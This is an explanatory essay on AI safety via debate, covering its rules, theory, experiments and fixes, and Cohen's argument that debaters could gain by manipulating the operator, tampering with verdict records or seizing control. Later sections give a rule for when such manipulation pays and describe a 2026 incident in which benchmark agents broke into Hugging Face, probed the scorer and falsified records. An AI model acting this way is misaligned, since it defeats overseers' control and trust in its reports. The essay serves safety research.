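# AI safety via debate and the debaters' incentive to manipulate the human operator

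## Setting up a debate: the players, the rules and the intended result

AI safety via debate is a proposal for training AI systems on questions that people cannot answer or check unaided. Two AI systems argue over a question, a human decides which of them won, and training reinforces whatever the winner did. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, set out the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Others, mostly at Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and a handful of universities, have since revised its rules several times. In 2020 Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, raised a different kind of objection from those that prompted the revisions. He argued that a debater could also win by tricking the human into running code that seizes control and enters the verdict itself. How serious this problem is depends on exactly what the debaters are rewarded for.

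### Why rating answers is not enough

In much of AI training, people rate a system's answers, and training shifts the system toward the kind of answer that earns high ratings. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much a person can contribute. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. They cannot perform others but can still judge the result. For example, few people could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, yet anyone can see whether the robot landed one. For a third kind of task, the finished work is too hard for people to check, so their ratings measure how good the answer looks.

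Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system that is better at a task than its supervisor, with less effort than doing the task would take. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, compares this to hiring a physicist and paying according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect answers. It also describes an agent in a three-dimensional simulator that learned the wrong behaviour because it looked right in the flat video clip the human rater saw. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, by Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), gives a more current example, in which an AI agent carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. Nobody thinks to tell the agent not to compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and write up the most surprising one, and if it does, a reader of the finished paper may have no way of noticing.

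In debate, a second AI system, about as capable as the first, helps check the first system's answer and is rewarded for finding flaws in it. The human then only has to choose between two systems that both have more knowledge than the human does, much as a jury chooses between opposing expert witnesses.

Two AI systems, the debaters, argue before a judge, which may be a person or a model that imitates one. The judge's decision on who won, called the verdict, determines both debaters' rewards. The term "operator" refers to a human judge as someone who can also act in the world, for instance by typing a command or running a program. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains the other loses. The system trains by self-play, competing against copies of itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did to master Go and chess. If training goes well, it settles at an equilibrium, a pair of strategies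 where neither debater can gain by changing only its own strategy.

A debate can fail in two largely unrelated ways. The first is that the debate runs as planned but the judge believes a wrong answer, because the lie was persuasive or the rebuttal was hard to follow. The second is that a debater may lead the operator to do something, such as running a piece of code, that takes away the operator's control over the verdict, so that the operator's beliefs about the question hardly matter. Irving and colleagues mention the second danger in a short passage on "mind hacks" and software flaws, but nearly everything they and their successors proved or measured concerns the first. What a debater would gain by seizing control of the verdict has to be analyzed separately.

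### The game of 2018

The game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater won.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each debater maximizes its own probability of winning.

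A human judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as to pick the debater "who said the most useful true thing" as the winner.

The setup only partly resembles a courtroom or a debating contest. The debaters choose their own answers, so neither has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer and compete to support it better. A debater may also answer that the question cannot be settled, provided it can defend that answer against an opponent who disagrees. Unlike a team in a debating contest, which loses marks for every opposing argument it leaves unanswered, a debater here can win by exposing a flaw in any one of the opponent's arguments, which keeps debates short.

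The method rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold for some kinds of question and fail for others. Where it holds, a debater who lies should expect to lose to one who exposes the lie, and at equilibrium both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues also hope that ordinary training methods can find such an equilibrium and stay near it, and that the resulting debaters will be about as capable as systems trained without safety measures.

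These are hopes, as the researchers who voiced them acknowledged. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the company's plain-language announcement of the paper, concedes that self-play has worked well for Go but has no theoretical guarantee. For example, both debaters could learn honesty and, after meeting no lies for a while, forget how to refute them, so that one could start lying again and win. The research agenda *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) leaves open whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. On whether training will reach the intended outcome, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to the theory.

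The standard example is the question of where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska. The judge learns little from this alone, since a better place may well exist. The other debater, Bob, answers Bali, and the judge now leans toward Bob because Bali is warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, which the judge had not considered, and the judge swings back to Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater resigns because it has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. It does not stop when the judge feels sure, because the judge could have felt sure after Bob's first answer and again after Alice's objection, and was missing something both times.

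Alice also may not change her answer. If she responds to the Bali proposal with "no, Hawaii", Bob should win, because she had committed to defending Alaska and Bali was a sufficient objection to it. This rule makes sense for training, though not for friends planning a trip, because the purpose of training is to reward opening answers that survive the best available attack.

All of this happens during training. Irving and colleagues say that once a system has learned to open with answers it can defend, its users can stop after step 2 and take the answer, with no statements and no judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a later design in which the debate continues when the system is in use, but without the human. Users trust one debater's output as long as the other does not point out a flaw.

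A person need not judge every debate, even in training, and probably could not, since human time is limited. Irving and colleagues propose to collect human verdicts on some debates, train a model to predict those verdicts, and let the model judge most of the rest. The predictor can be weaker than the debaters if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, which the method already assumes. Comparing the model's verdict with a person's on the same debate shows how well the model imitates people. A debater in training would face the model most of the time and a human operator now and then, but human verdicts would still influence all of the training because the model learned from them.

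### How one line of argument can stand for a whole tree

A thorough answer to the vacation question would cover Bali's beaches, Alaska's summers, the current month, and Hawaii, which is both warm and in the United States. All the possible arguments form a tree, in which each statement has several possible replies and each reply has several more. Fully explaining why an answer is right takes the whole tree, and no one can read all of it. A single debate follows one path from the root to a leaf.

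Irving and colleagues hold that the path is still evidence about the whole tree if strong opponents chose it. In Go, the best first move depends on every possible continuation. An amateur cannot examine them all, but can watch two strong players finish a game and count the score. The result is some evidence of which moves were good, because each player had an incentive to steer toward the continuations where the other was weakest.

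To make the analysis exact, "AI safety via debate" replaces the human judge with a simple algorithm, H, that reads text and outputs yes or no, and works out which questions a debate in front of H can settle. It uses computational complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the length of the question. A computation takes polynomial time if its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the length, such as the square or cube, and theorists treat such computations as feasible. H must run in polynomial time, but the debaters may have unlimited computing power.

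Without a debate, the human H answers the question q alone. In complexity theory, this case corresponds to the class P, the questions that feasible algorithms can answer unaided, such as whether a given number is prime. Its counterpart in machine learning is supervised learning, where the system imitates answers that people can produce.

Suppose one AI system supplies a piece of evidence, x, for H to check. The answer to q is yes if some x makes H say yes, written ∃x H(q, x). This gives the class NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. A large sudoku puzzle, for example, may take a long time to fill in but only a minute to verify. Training a single system on human ratings corresponds to this level. The system can find things that its rater could not, but the rater must be able to recognize them.

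Adding an opponent lets H settle more kinds of question. On a question q, Alice offers x, Bob answers with y, and H decides. Alice can win if there is an x such that H says yes whatever Bob replies (∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)). One such question is whether a move in a game holds up against every possible reply, which no single piece of evidence could show H. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for all" and moves the debate up one level of what theorists call the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. PSPACE includes perfect play in any board game of limited length. It also includes simulating a deterministic physical system for an exponential number of steps, as long as a description of its state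 at any one moment stays small. By the 2018 theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal debaters produce the right answer.

A debate about counting primes shows how little the judge has to check. The question is how many primes lie below 16. The correct answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims seven. The rules require Alice to split the range at its midpoint and give a count for each half. Alice correctly counts four primes below 8, but that leaves three between 8 and 15, where there are only two. If the total is false, at least one half must be false, and Bob points to the upper one. Alice splits it again, correctly claiming one prime from 8 to 11 and falsely claiming two from 12 to 15. Bob picks the second range, and Alice assigns one prime to the pair 12 and 13 and one to the pair 14 and 15. Bob picks 14 and 15. Alice has to say which of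 them is prime, and says 15. The judge tests 15, finds that it is divisible by 3, and Bob wins.

The judge did a few additions and tested one number. If Alice had said six at the outset, every later split could have been true as well, and Bob would have had no error to point to. The number of rounds grows with the number of digits, not with the quantity of numbers in the range. For numbers of up to 200 binary digits, there are about 10⁶⁰ candidates, but the debate needs only 200 halvings.

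The judge can read even less. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a design in which one debater writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, the other names one operation as wrong, and the judge looks up only that operation. For a circuit of s logic gates, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates. The paper proves more generally that if debate can efficiently decide a question, it can do so with a judge who reads a number of bits that grows only as the logarithm of the question's length.

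Theorists have known since the early 1990s that a single untrusted prover can convince a feasible verifier of anything in PSPACE, if the verifier asks suitably random questions. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that this result requires a computation with an explicit mathematical definition, so it fails when some of the steps consist of asking a human, whose judgement nobody can write out as a formula. Debate addresses this problem by adding a second prover with an interest in exposing errors. According to the paper, the two systems must have proper incentives to debate, must be equally able, and must include one that is truthful. The paper's alternative needs only one prover in special cases, for instance where a small fraction of wrong human answers would leave the result unchanged.

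Irving and colleagues present the hierarchy of complexity classes as an analogy, and no one expects a trainable system to solve every problem in PSPACE. They infer from it that the human's limited ability to check answers need not limit what the AI system can learn to answer honestly. That conclusion depends on the idealized assumptions that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge can be chosen to suit the problem, whereas a human judge can't be tailored to it.

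### The experiment with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 could not hold a debate worth judging, so Irving and colleagues tried the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Their judge was a neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. They trained it beforehand on lit pixels chosen at random and then left it unchanged. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 48.2% of the time from four.

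Both debaters saw the full image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing lit pixels until the judge had six, or four in the harder version. They could choose which pixels to show but could not misreport them. A search program played both sides without any training. Before each move, it tried 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge's scores, which comes close to the optimal play that the theory assumes. The honest side won on 88.9% of the images when the judge saw six pixels and on 85.2% when it saw four.

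Those results depend on a rule that the liar must commit to a false digit before the first pixel is revealed. Without the rule, the honest side won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. When the honest debater also had to move first, the four-pixel figure fell to 51.0%, barely better than with random pixels. An uncommitted liar wins if the judge picks any wrong digit, and can change which digit it suggests as the revealed pixels allow. Once the liar is committed to an 8, the honest debater can reveal pixels that an 8 would not have, which is how the rule helps in the Hawaii example too. The scoring also favoured the liar, since the researchers played out all nine false digits for each image and counted the image as a loss for the honest side if any of them won.

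Most of the successful lies passed a digit off as an 8 or a 9, such as a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. This is probably because the rules let debaters reveal only lit pixels, which limited what an honest debater could prove. It could not, for example, show that a digit wasn't an 8 by pointing to a dark pixel where an 8 would have a lit one.

The experiment is weak evidence about powerful AI systems because its debaters knew more than the judge but did not reason better, and every pixel they showed was real. OpenAI staff also played a less restricted game themselves, using photographs of cats and dogs, in which the debaters could say anything and reveal one true pixel. The honest player tended to win, though the staff kept no formal score. Debates between language models have since replaced both games as the serious test of the method.

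### Faults in the rules and their repairs

In late 2019 Barnes and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tested debate in ordinary language by having people argue over tricky physics questions, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. One person defended the right answer and another a wrong one, and the team wanted judges to pick correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. In free-form text, the dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered away from their weak points, so the team made each round narrow down to one disputed sub-claim. Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity, claiming afterwards to have meant whatever suited them. Cross-examination addressed this by letting a debater question a copy of the opponent, saved at the moment of the original statement. The copy does not know where the argument went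 next, and the debater may quote any inconsistency to the judge.

The count of primes also shows a more serious problem. Bob won by knowing which half of a range held the false count. For very large numbers, finding this out takes an enormous computation, which the theorem assumes Bob can do but a real debater cannot. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that dishonest human debaters could often exploit this gap with what the two call obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a fatal error somewhere that neither debater can locate. Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. A quick test proves that the number is not prime. The dishonest debater says that it is, and splits this into the claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and that it has none between X and the number itself. The honest debater knows that at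 least one of these is false but cannot say which without going some way toward factoring the number. The dishonest debater can also say that the honest proof must contain a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would fool a judge for long, because the two arguments look so different. They were more worried by the physics debates, where they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying and saw no way to tell these from honest ones. They concluded that the earlier hope had been "overly optimistic", and that judges can trust only arguments small enough, or robust enough, for a more or less random search to find the flaw.

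Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, removes the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. The honest debater can always win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a dishonest one with no such limit. One debater writes out the complete argument step by step, the other may point to a single step as wrong, and people judge that step. Because the whole argument is written out and there is a fixed procedure for checking each step, a dishonest debater cannot hide an error that would take an infeasible search to find. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The first debater goes through the published studies, excludes one as flawed, and states a probability of three quarters that a human reader would agree. If the other debater objects, human raters look at that one study,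 and the first debater wins if close to three quarters of them agree. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is, but in the version that allows for fallible, varying human answers, the constant in the published proof runs into the millions. The bigger drawback is that someone must be able to write out the full argument in a form that people could check, given enough patience, whereas part of debate's appeal had been that it seemed to avoid this requirement.

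Prover-estimator debate brings back the step-by-step narrowing and changes who has to find the flaw. In this design, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Alice breaks a claim into sub-claims and Bob merely gives a probability for each. Alice must then pick a sub-claim on which Bob's figure is off, say whether it is too high or too low, and collect a reward in proportion to the error. Suppose that Alice has hidden one false sub-claim among q of them so well that Alice cannot find it either. Bob gives each a 1/q chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, Bob's figure is off by only 1/q, and Alice earns next to nothing; another round of the same trick shrinks the error to 1/q² at most. Obfuscation no longer pays. But Bob's freedom to doubt everything a little also defeats true arguments that collapse when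 any one of many parts fails. The guarantee for honest debaters therefore requires what the paper calls stability: if each sub-claim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρ times ε, for some modest number ρ. If two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to fall before the majority tipped, and ρ is 4. A long mathematical proof is at the other extreme. Where no stable argument exists the rules reject the claim, true or false, which the designers regard as erring on the side of safety. (Their first preprint defined stability wrongly and had an error in its main theorem; the version of July 2026 corrects both.)

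That design has two weaknesses. Its guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds on average over many questions, not for each one, and Bob's winning strategy may depend in complicated ways on Alice's. Li and colleagues removed both in October 2026, for the same class of problems, with a simpler rule. Once Alice has split a claim into parts, Bob either shows that the split is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses, or picks one part to pursue. Say the claim is that most papers in a field support some statistical assumption, and Alice asserts that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, Alice must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, so Bob, by choosing at random among the supposedly favourable ones, has at least a one in four chance of picking a misdescribed one. If Alice instead asserts that 50 papers out of 99 support the assumption, a single error would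 overturn the majority, so Bob may object to the split. With five levels of splitting, Bob's chance of following a lie all the way down is at least one in 1,024 (4⁵). The debate must therefore be repeated thousands of times, but a complete search through 99 sub-claims at each of five levels would cover more than nine billion. Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules can do essentially better on a given problem as long as human judgement enters only as a black box that takes a question and returns an answer.

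### The judge as the theorems define it

All of these designs treat the judge as a black box. In the 2018 theorem, the judge is an algorithm H that turns text into a yes or a no. In the 2026 analysis of the judge's reading time, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the judge as a machine that looks up a few bits and computes a fixed function of them. In prover-estimator debate, the judge is a program that returns a payoff between −1 and 1 and has access to another function that represents human opinion. Under these definitions, a debater's statements can affect only the verdict.

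A real transcript can have effects beyond the verdict, even when the verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows this for the doubly-efficient design, in which one debater reports a probability at each step and the judge tolerates small inaccuracies. The debater can shade each report within that tolerance to convey information to the judge about an unrelated matter, and still win. The amount per step is small, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of steps. The judge in this paper is also mathematical and only receives information, whereas a human operator can also act, for instance by running code. The judge in the theorems can only return a verdict, so none of the guarantees covers a debater that wins by getting the operator to do something else.

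## Working out what each debater gains by controlling the operator

In practice, a debate is decided when a person reads the transcript and presses a key, and a computer records who won. In *The “AI Debate” Debate*, Cohen (2020) objects that a debater could gain by interfering with this process. His main concern is that either debater has a reason to get the operator to run a program that would seize power, take the operator's place and declare that debater the winner. His one-sentence statement of this idea combines four claims, some much better supported than others.

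### From reward to the operator's keyboard

The safest claim is that each debater's reward depends on the verdict, because the designers built the game that way. They can't reward truth directly, because they use debate for questions whose true answers they can't recognize unaided.

The theorems treat the verdict as the output of a function, but in a laboratory it is almost certainly a physical event. The operator presses a key, the keystroke becomes an entry in a file, and the training program reads that entry as a number. Changing the keystroke, the entry or the number changes the reward, whatever the operator believes about the question.

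Cohen also assumes that the operator can act on what the debaters write. A debater can cause harm even though it produces only text, because people often act on what they read. If the question concerns software, for example, running a program that one debater supplies may be the sensible way to check a claim.

The most speculative claim is that the code could then take over. The debater would have to write such a program, and the program would have to work against people trying to stop it. Winning a single debate takes much less, because a program that altered only the file of verdicts would deliver the reward if nobody noticed in time. Cohen focuses on takeover because he expects people to notice. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, he argues that people will shut off a system that does anything that looks bad before it has taken control,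 so lesser tampering is a poor way to collect reward over a long period.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) make the same objection to debate in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*. They describe a debate over a yes-or-no question in which one system earns reward if the operator decides yes and the other if the operator decides no. They write that either system would gain from acquiring enough power to intervene and settle the matter. Unlike in the 2018 game, the debaters do not choose their answers, so one of them usually has to defend a falsehood and has more reason than the other to look for another way to win.

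Cohen worries less about judges who cannot follow the arguments than about a takeover, because people could notice the first problem and adjust the rules until debate worked, or give up on it, but a takeover would leave no chance to adjust anything. In the discussion below the post, Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, questioned how much the takeover scenario matters in practice. He argued that if a developer's own AI system could easily kill people to win a debate, someone else's system would probably have killed them already to take their money. Cohen replied that the leading one or two teams might have a system that dangerous for months, perhaps more than a year, before anyone else did. Their disagreement about takeover has little bearing on a debater that only falsifies a record.

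### Why a perfect judge would not remove the incentive

Cohen's objection to debate is a special case of a broader argument about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose outputs that bring a numerical reward. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that an idealized agent of this kind can never tell from its observations whether its goal is the reward itself or what the reward is supposed to indicate.

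*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a popular account by Cohen and Hutter in The Conversation, explains this with a magic box. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera shows the number to the agent, which tries to make it as high as possible. After a while, everything the agent has observed fits two explanations, because its reward may match either the number on the box or the number the camera records. The agent can test this by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera, and the reward will match the paper. From then on, the agent does best by controlling what the camera records, and it can always reduce the risk of losing that control a little further by using more energy and keeping people away.

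In a debate, the operator's judgement corresponds to the box and the recorded verdict to the camera. The two have agreed in every past debate, so a debater's experience fits equally well with being rewarded for either one. The box is never wrong, so the argument also applies to a debate with a flawless judge. Cross-examination, prover-estimator debate and the other fixes to the rules make the judge's conclusion more reliable, but they don't reduce what a debater would gain by replacing the judge.

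The argument depends on several assumptions, which Cohen discusses in the interview. The agent must test hypotheses about where its reward comes from, and it must have no strong built-in bias toward the explanation its designers intended. It must give up little by running the test compared with the reward at stake. There must also be some way of taking control, and the agent must be able to find it and beat the people who resist. A debater might not meet all of these conditions. For instance, if it counts only the reward from the present debate, it has little reason to run an experiment that takes up much of that debate.

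### When an attempt pays

Suppose that a debater does pursue the verdict for its own sake. Whether it gains by trying to manipulate the operator depends on three probabilities. Let p be its chance of winning by argument alone, r the chance that manipulation succeeds and gives it control of the verdict, and p′ the chance that it still wins after a failed attempt. Manipulation pays if

r + (1 − r)p′ > p

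The left side is the debater's total chance of winning if it tries, because it wins if the attempt succeeds and may still win if the attempt fails. Equivalently, r must exceed (p − p′)/(1 − p′). The numbers below are illustrative, not measured.

In an even debate where the operator notices every failed attempt at manipulation and declares the other side the winner, p is 0.5 and p′ is 0. Manipulation then improves a debater's chance of winning only if it works more than half the time. Few tricks are that reliable, so a debater in this position does better to keep arguing.

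Now suppose the same debater's argument has collapsed, leaving it a 5% chance of winning (p = 0.05). A trick that works 8% of the time (r = 0.08) is now worth trying, even though the debater will certainly lose if the trick fails. For a debater about to resign, p is close to zero, and almost any trick is better than giving up. Better judging strengthens this incentive in one respect, because it lowers a debater's chance of winning by argument when its answer is false.

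If failures go unnoticed, a failed attempt doesn't lower the debater's chance of winning, so p′ equals p. The threshold for r is then zero, and any chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile. The gain is r(1 − p), so a trick that works once in a hundred tries raises an even debater's chance of winning from 50% to 50.5%. This case is the most worrying of the three because the debater needs neither desperation nor a good trick. Making failed attempts visible can therefore matter as much as making them rarer. An opponent may affect both r and p′, by warning the operator or by making its own attempt.

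Designers could also punish a failed attempt more heavily than a lost debate. Suppose people catch one failed attempt in ten. If being caught only means losing the debate, a debater with a 5% chance of winning benefits from trying any trick that works more than about 0.5% of the time. If the penalty for being caught is as large as the reward for winning, the trick has to work about 10% of the time. The penalty therefore helps considerably even when detection is poor. It has no effect on an attempt that succeeds, because the debater then controls the reward.

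The probabilities in the rule are the debater's own estimates. A debater that overrates its tricks or underrates the operator's vigilance will therefore attempt tricks that accurate estimates would rule out. The operator has to deal with these attempts even when they know the tricks would fail.

### Where the incentive points when a model is the judge

In most training debates the judge would be a model, so every step from argument to reward would happen inside computers. The judge model reads the transcript and computes a score, the scoring code turns the score into a reward, and the machine stores the reward until the training program uses it. The decision rule still applies, with r as the chance of altering the result at one of these steps.

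The 2021 article by Cohen and colleagues describes the problem for a single system that a person rewards. By the time the person leaves the room, the rewards are stored in computer memory, which can still be changed. The system might have learned that its reward is whatever the person gives, or that it is whatever number the computer has stored. The two explanations predict the same rewards as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But under the second, the system could gain by getting the person to start some process that later changes the stored number.

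*Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, examines when a system has reason to interfere with its reward process as a means to its ends. Reward tampering means getting reward by changing the process that delivers it, so what the judge concludes no longer matters. A debater might instead find a phrase that confuses the judge model into naming the wrong winner. That would be a failure of judgement, since the model would still be deciding the debate, only badly.

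A debater that only prints text for a model to read has no obvious way to reach the scoring code, but one that can run programs, for example to check its own calculations, may be able to reach it without persuading anybody. Engineers also maintain the code, read some of the transcripts and decide whether to continue the training run, so a debater could try to use any of them in the way that Cohen describes. Removing the human judge means fewer conversations in which someone could be tricked, but leaves more of the reward process to machines that nobody is watching at that moment.

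### Whether training produces a system that pursues reward

The decision rule describes what a debater would do if it pursued the verdict for its own sake, but training may not produce such a debater. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward shapes a system's behaviour during training without necessarily becoming its goal. In Turner's example, someone trains a robot to put trash in a bin by pressing a button whenever it does so. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the trash going in, and those computations were about trash. Even if the robot later works out what the button does, it has no motive to seize it, because nothing in its training strengthened a tendency to pursue button presses. By the same reasoning, a debater that won thousands of training debates by finding flaws in arguments would become disposed to find such flaws.

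Turner cites evolution as a precedent. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people do not generally aim for that. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever regularly accompanies it, so one cannot tell from a system's high reward what it is pursuing.

Christiano replied in the comments that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will usually get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to do the task. He therefore expects training to select for reward-seeking over time. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, pointed out that seeking reward and doing the task constantly differ in small ways, because a system that learns from human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like. Cohen answered in the interview that a system is unlikely to become far better than any person at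 getting reward without trying to get it. He considers evolution a poor precedent because it is slow and responds only to what actually happens, so it has had no time to prepare people for sperm banks. A training program with a model of the world could simulate such things, and can rehearse situations that have never occurred.

A debater could aim to be honest, to convince the operator, or to be recorded as the winner. Operators make mistakes, so training will sometimes reward a debater for convincing them of something false. By Finnveden's point, training should therefore gradually favour the goal of convincing the operator over honesty. But training can favour the goal of being recorded as the winner over convincing the operator only if the record and the operator's opinion differ in some debate, which requires an error or tampering. A debater whose goal is to convince the operator has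 no use for a program that replaces the operator.

Much therefore depends on whether an attempt ever succeeds during training. Suppose a training run contains ten million debates, a debater tries to tamper with the operator in one debate in a thousand, and one attempt in a million succeeds. The expected number of successes is 0.01, so the run will almost certainly contain none, and training will not specifically reinforce tampering. Turner makes a similar point about the theorems that guarantee a learning program will find the best possible strategy. They assume the program eventually tries everything, and a real system that did so would soon destroy itself. Turner advises keeping the button out of the system's reach until the system can understand the effects of pressing it.

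The commenters disagreed about how much protection this gives. Steve Byrnes argued that a system that already values the task and understands its own situation may avoid experiences that would change its values. Christiano doubted that gaps in a system's experience would make it value the task over the reward, unless reward matched the task perfectly in practice. Training is also far more likely to include small successes at manipulating the operator than large ones. An operator could easily accept a debater's excuse for restarting a lost debate, even if no operator ever hands over control of a laboratory during training.

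A system that plans ahead does not need to discover a rewarded action by chance. Turner limits the claim to methods that make rewarded outputs more likely without the system predicting its reward and choosing accordingly. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question posted in response, cites the writer gwern as holding that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Debate copies the self-play of AlphaZero, which searches ahead and picks moves by their predicted result, so in that sense AlphaZero does pursue winning. It is safe because its model of the world contains only a board and pieces. A debater has to know about people and computers to argue well, and the same knowledge would let it plan to control the operator even if it had never tried to before.

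Turner's original argument is also weaker for today's language models. They learn about reward from text long before reinforcement learning begins, so this training has some reasoning about reward to strengthen from the start. Turner has since accepted this and considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still does not expect ordinary training to produce it. Even a debater that did not care about reward could benefit from controlling the operator. Turner's essay quotes Quintin Pope's remark that an AI system would probably want control over the button anyway, to prevent training from changing its values in ways it would not endorse.

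### Reward tampering in 2025 and 2026

Through 2025, language models often cheated on their tasks, but usually without tampering with the scoring process. A model asked to write a program might write one that contained the expected answers to the tests. In *2025-era reward hacking*, Turner argues that such cases do not refute the 2022 essay, which concerned systems that pursue the reward signal itself. One commenter there doubts that the distinction is natural, and another replies by suggesting that we look at where a system intervenes on the causal chain that leads to reward. In a debate, a debater who persuades the operator of a falsehood intervenes earlier on that chain than one who forges the verdict. Turner also points to an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step from flattery to rewriting its own reward code. The model rewrote the code in well under 1% of about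 33,000 trials.

Interference came much closer to the reward in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported at first that the agents had wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, then sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the automated scorer worked.

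About 1,200 agents took part in the unauthorized communication, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks that the benchmark's developers had included by mistake. Their position resembled that of the losing debater, since an honest attempt had almost no chance of passing. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, the agents took less than four hours to develop a cheat that worked for the whole benchmark, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it, because they believed it would read the record of their work and disqualify them. OpenAI had never put a check of the records in place. At least 20% of the agents in METR's sample expressed clear interest in altering their records, and about 7% of the records contained small-scale falsifications. METR did not see the agents find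 a general way past the scorer during the period it examined.

This is stronger evidence for Cohen's premise than anything from 2025. The agents already had answers, and they worked together at length on the process that would grade them. But this does not show that each agent was pursuing its own reward. Some agents risked failing their own task by volunteering for experiments to gather information for the others, which a strict maximizer of its own score would not do. The sacrifice was often small, since the agents organizing these experiments looked for volunteers with little budget left, and some volunteers already expected to be disqualified. The agents may also have understood their task as passing the benchmark. METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, so the incident cannot resolve the disagreement between Turner and Christiano.

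The incident is also weaker evidence about human operators than about scoring code. Wherever METR found agents reasoning about altering their records, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. They could also act on other computers directly, whereas a debater confined to text would have to work through a person. We can't estimate from the incident how often that would succeed.

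## Estimating how far an opponent protects the operator

A debater that can only write text has to act by influencing the operator, who also reads the text of an opponent that wants this debater to lose. "AI safety via debate" relies on that opponent as a safeguard, but Cohen expects much less from it. How far the opponent protects the operator depends on how often it can stop an attempt at manipulation and on whether it tries to manipulate the operator itself.

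### The arguments for and against

Irving and colleagues accept that a capable, misaligned AI system might talk a person into doing something dangerous through text alone, but they doubt that a single short sentence could do it. If the rules keep statements short, manipulation would take many of them, and the opponent can speak in between. Suppose Alice is leading the operator, step by step, toward running a program. Bob can win the debate by explaining what the program would do, so he has a reason to expose Alice even if he doesn't care about the operator. Irving and colleagues apply the same reasoning to attacks on the software that runs the debate.

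They also expect some early signs of manipulation during training. For instance, a debater that is starting to learn how to manipulate people might begin to win every time it speaks first. Developers could notice this and step in, unless the first successful attempt frees the system from their control.

They then raise a difficulty they call an "uneasy dichotomy". The operator may be safe because the debaters stay honest throughout training and never attempt manipulation, or because debate works well enough to correct a debater that suddenly turns to it. Ideally both would hold. But if the operator has been safe only because no debater attempted manipulation, no opponent has practiced stopping it, and there is little reason to expect the correction to work when it is needed. Practice requires real attempts, any of which might succeed. For the related problem of debaters who forget how to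 refute lies, Irving and colleagues suggest training against a pool of opponents saved at earlier stages. This could preserve skill against old tricks, but the pool contains no tricks that debaters haven't used yet.

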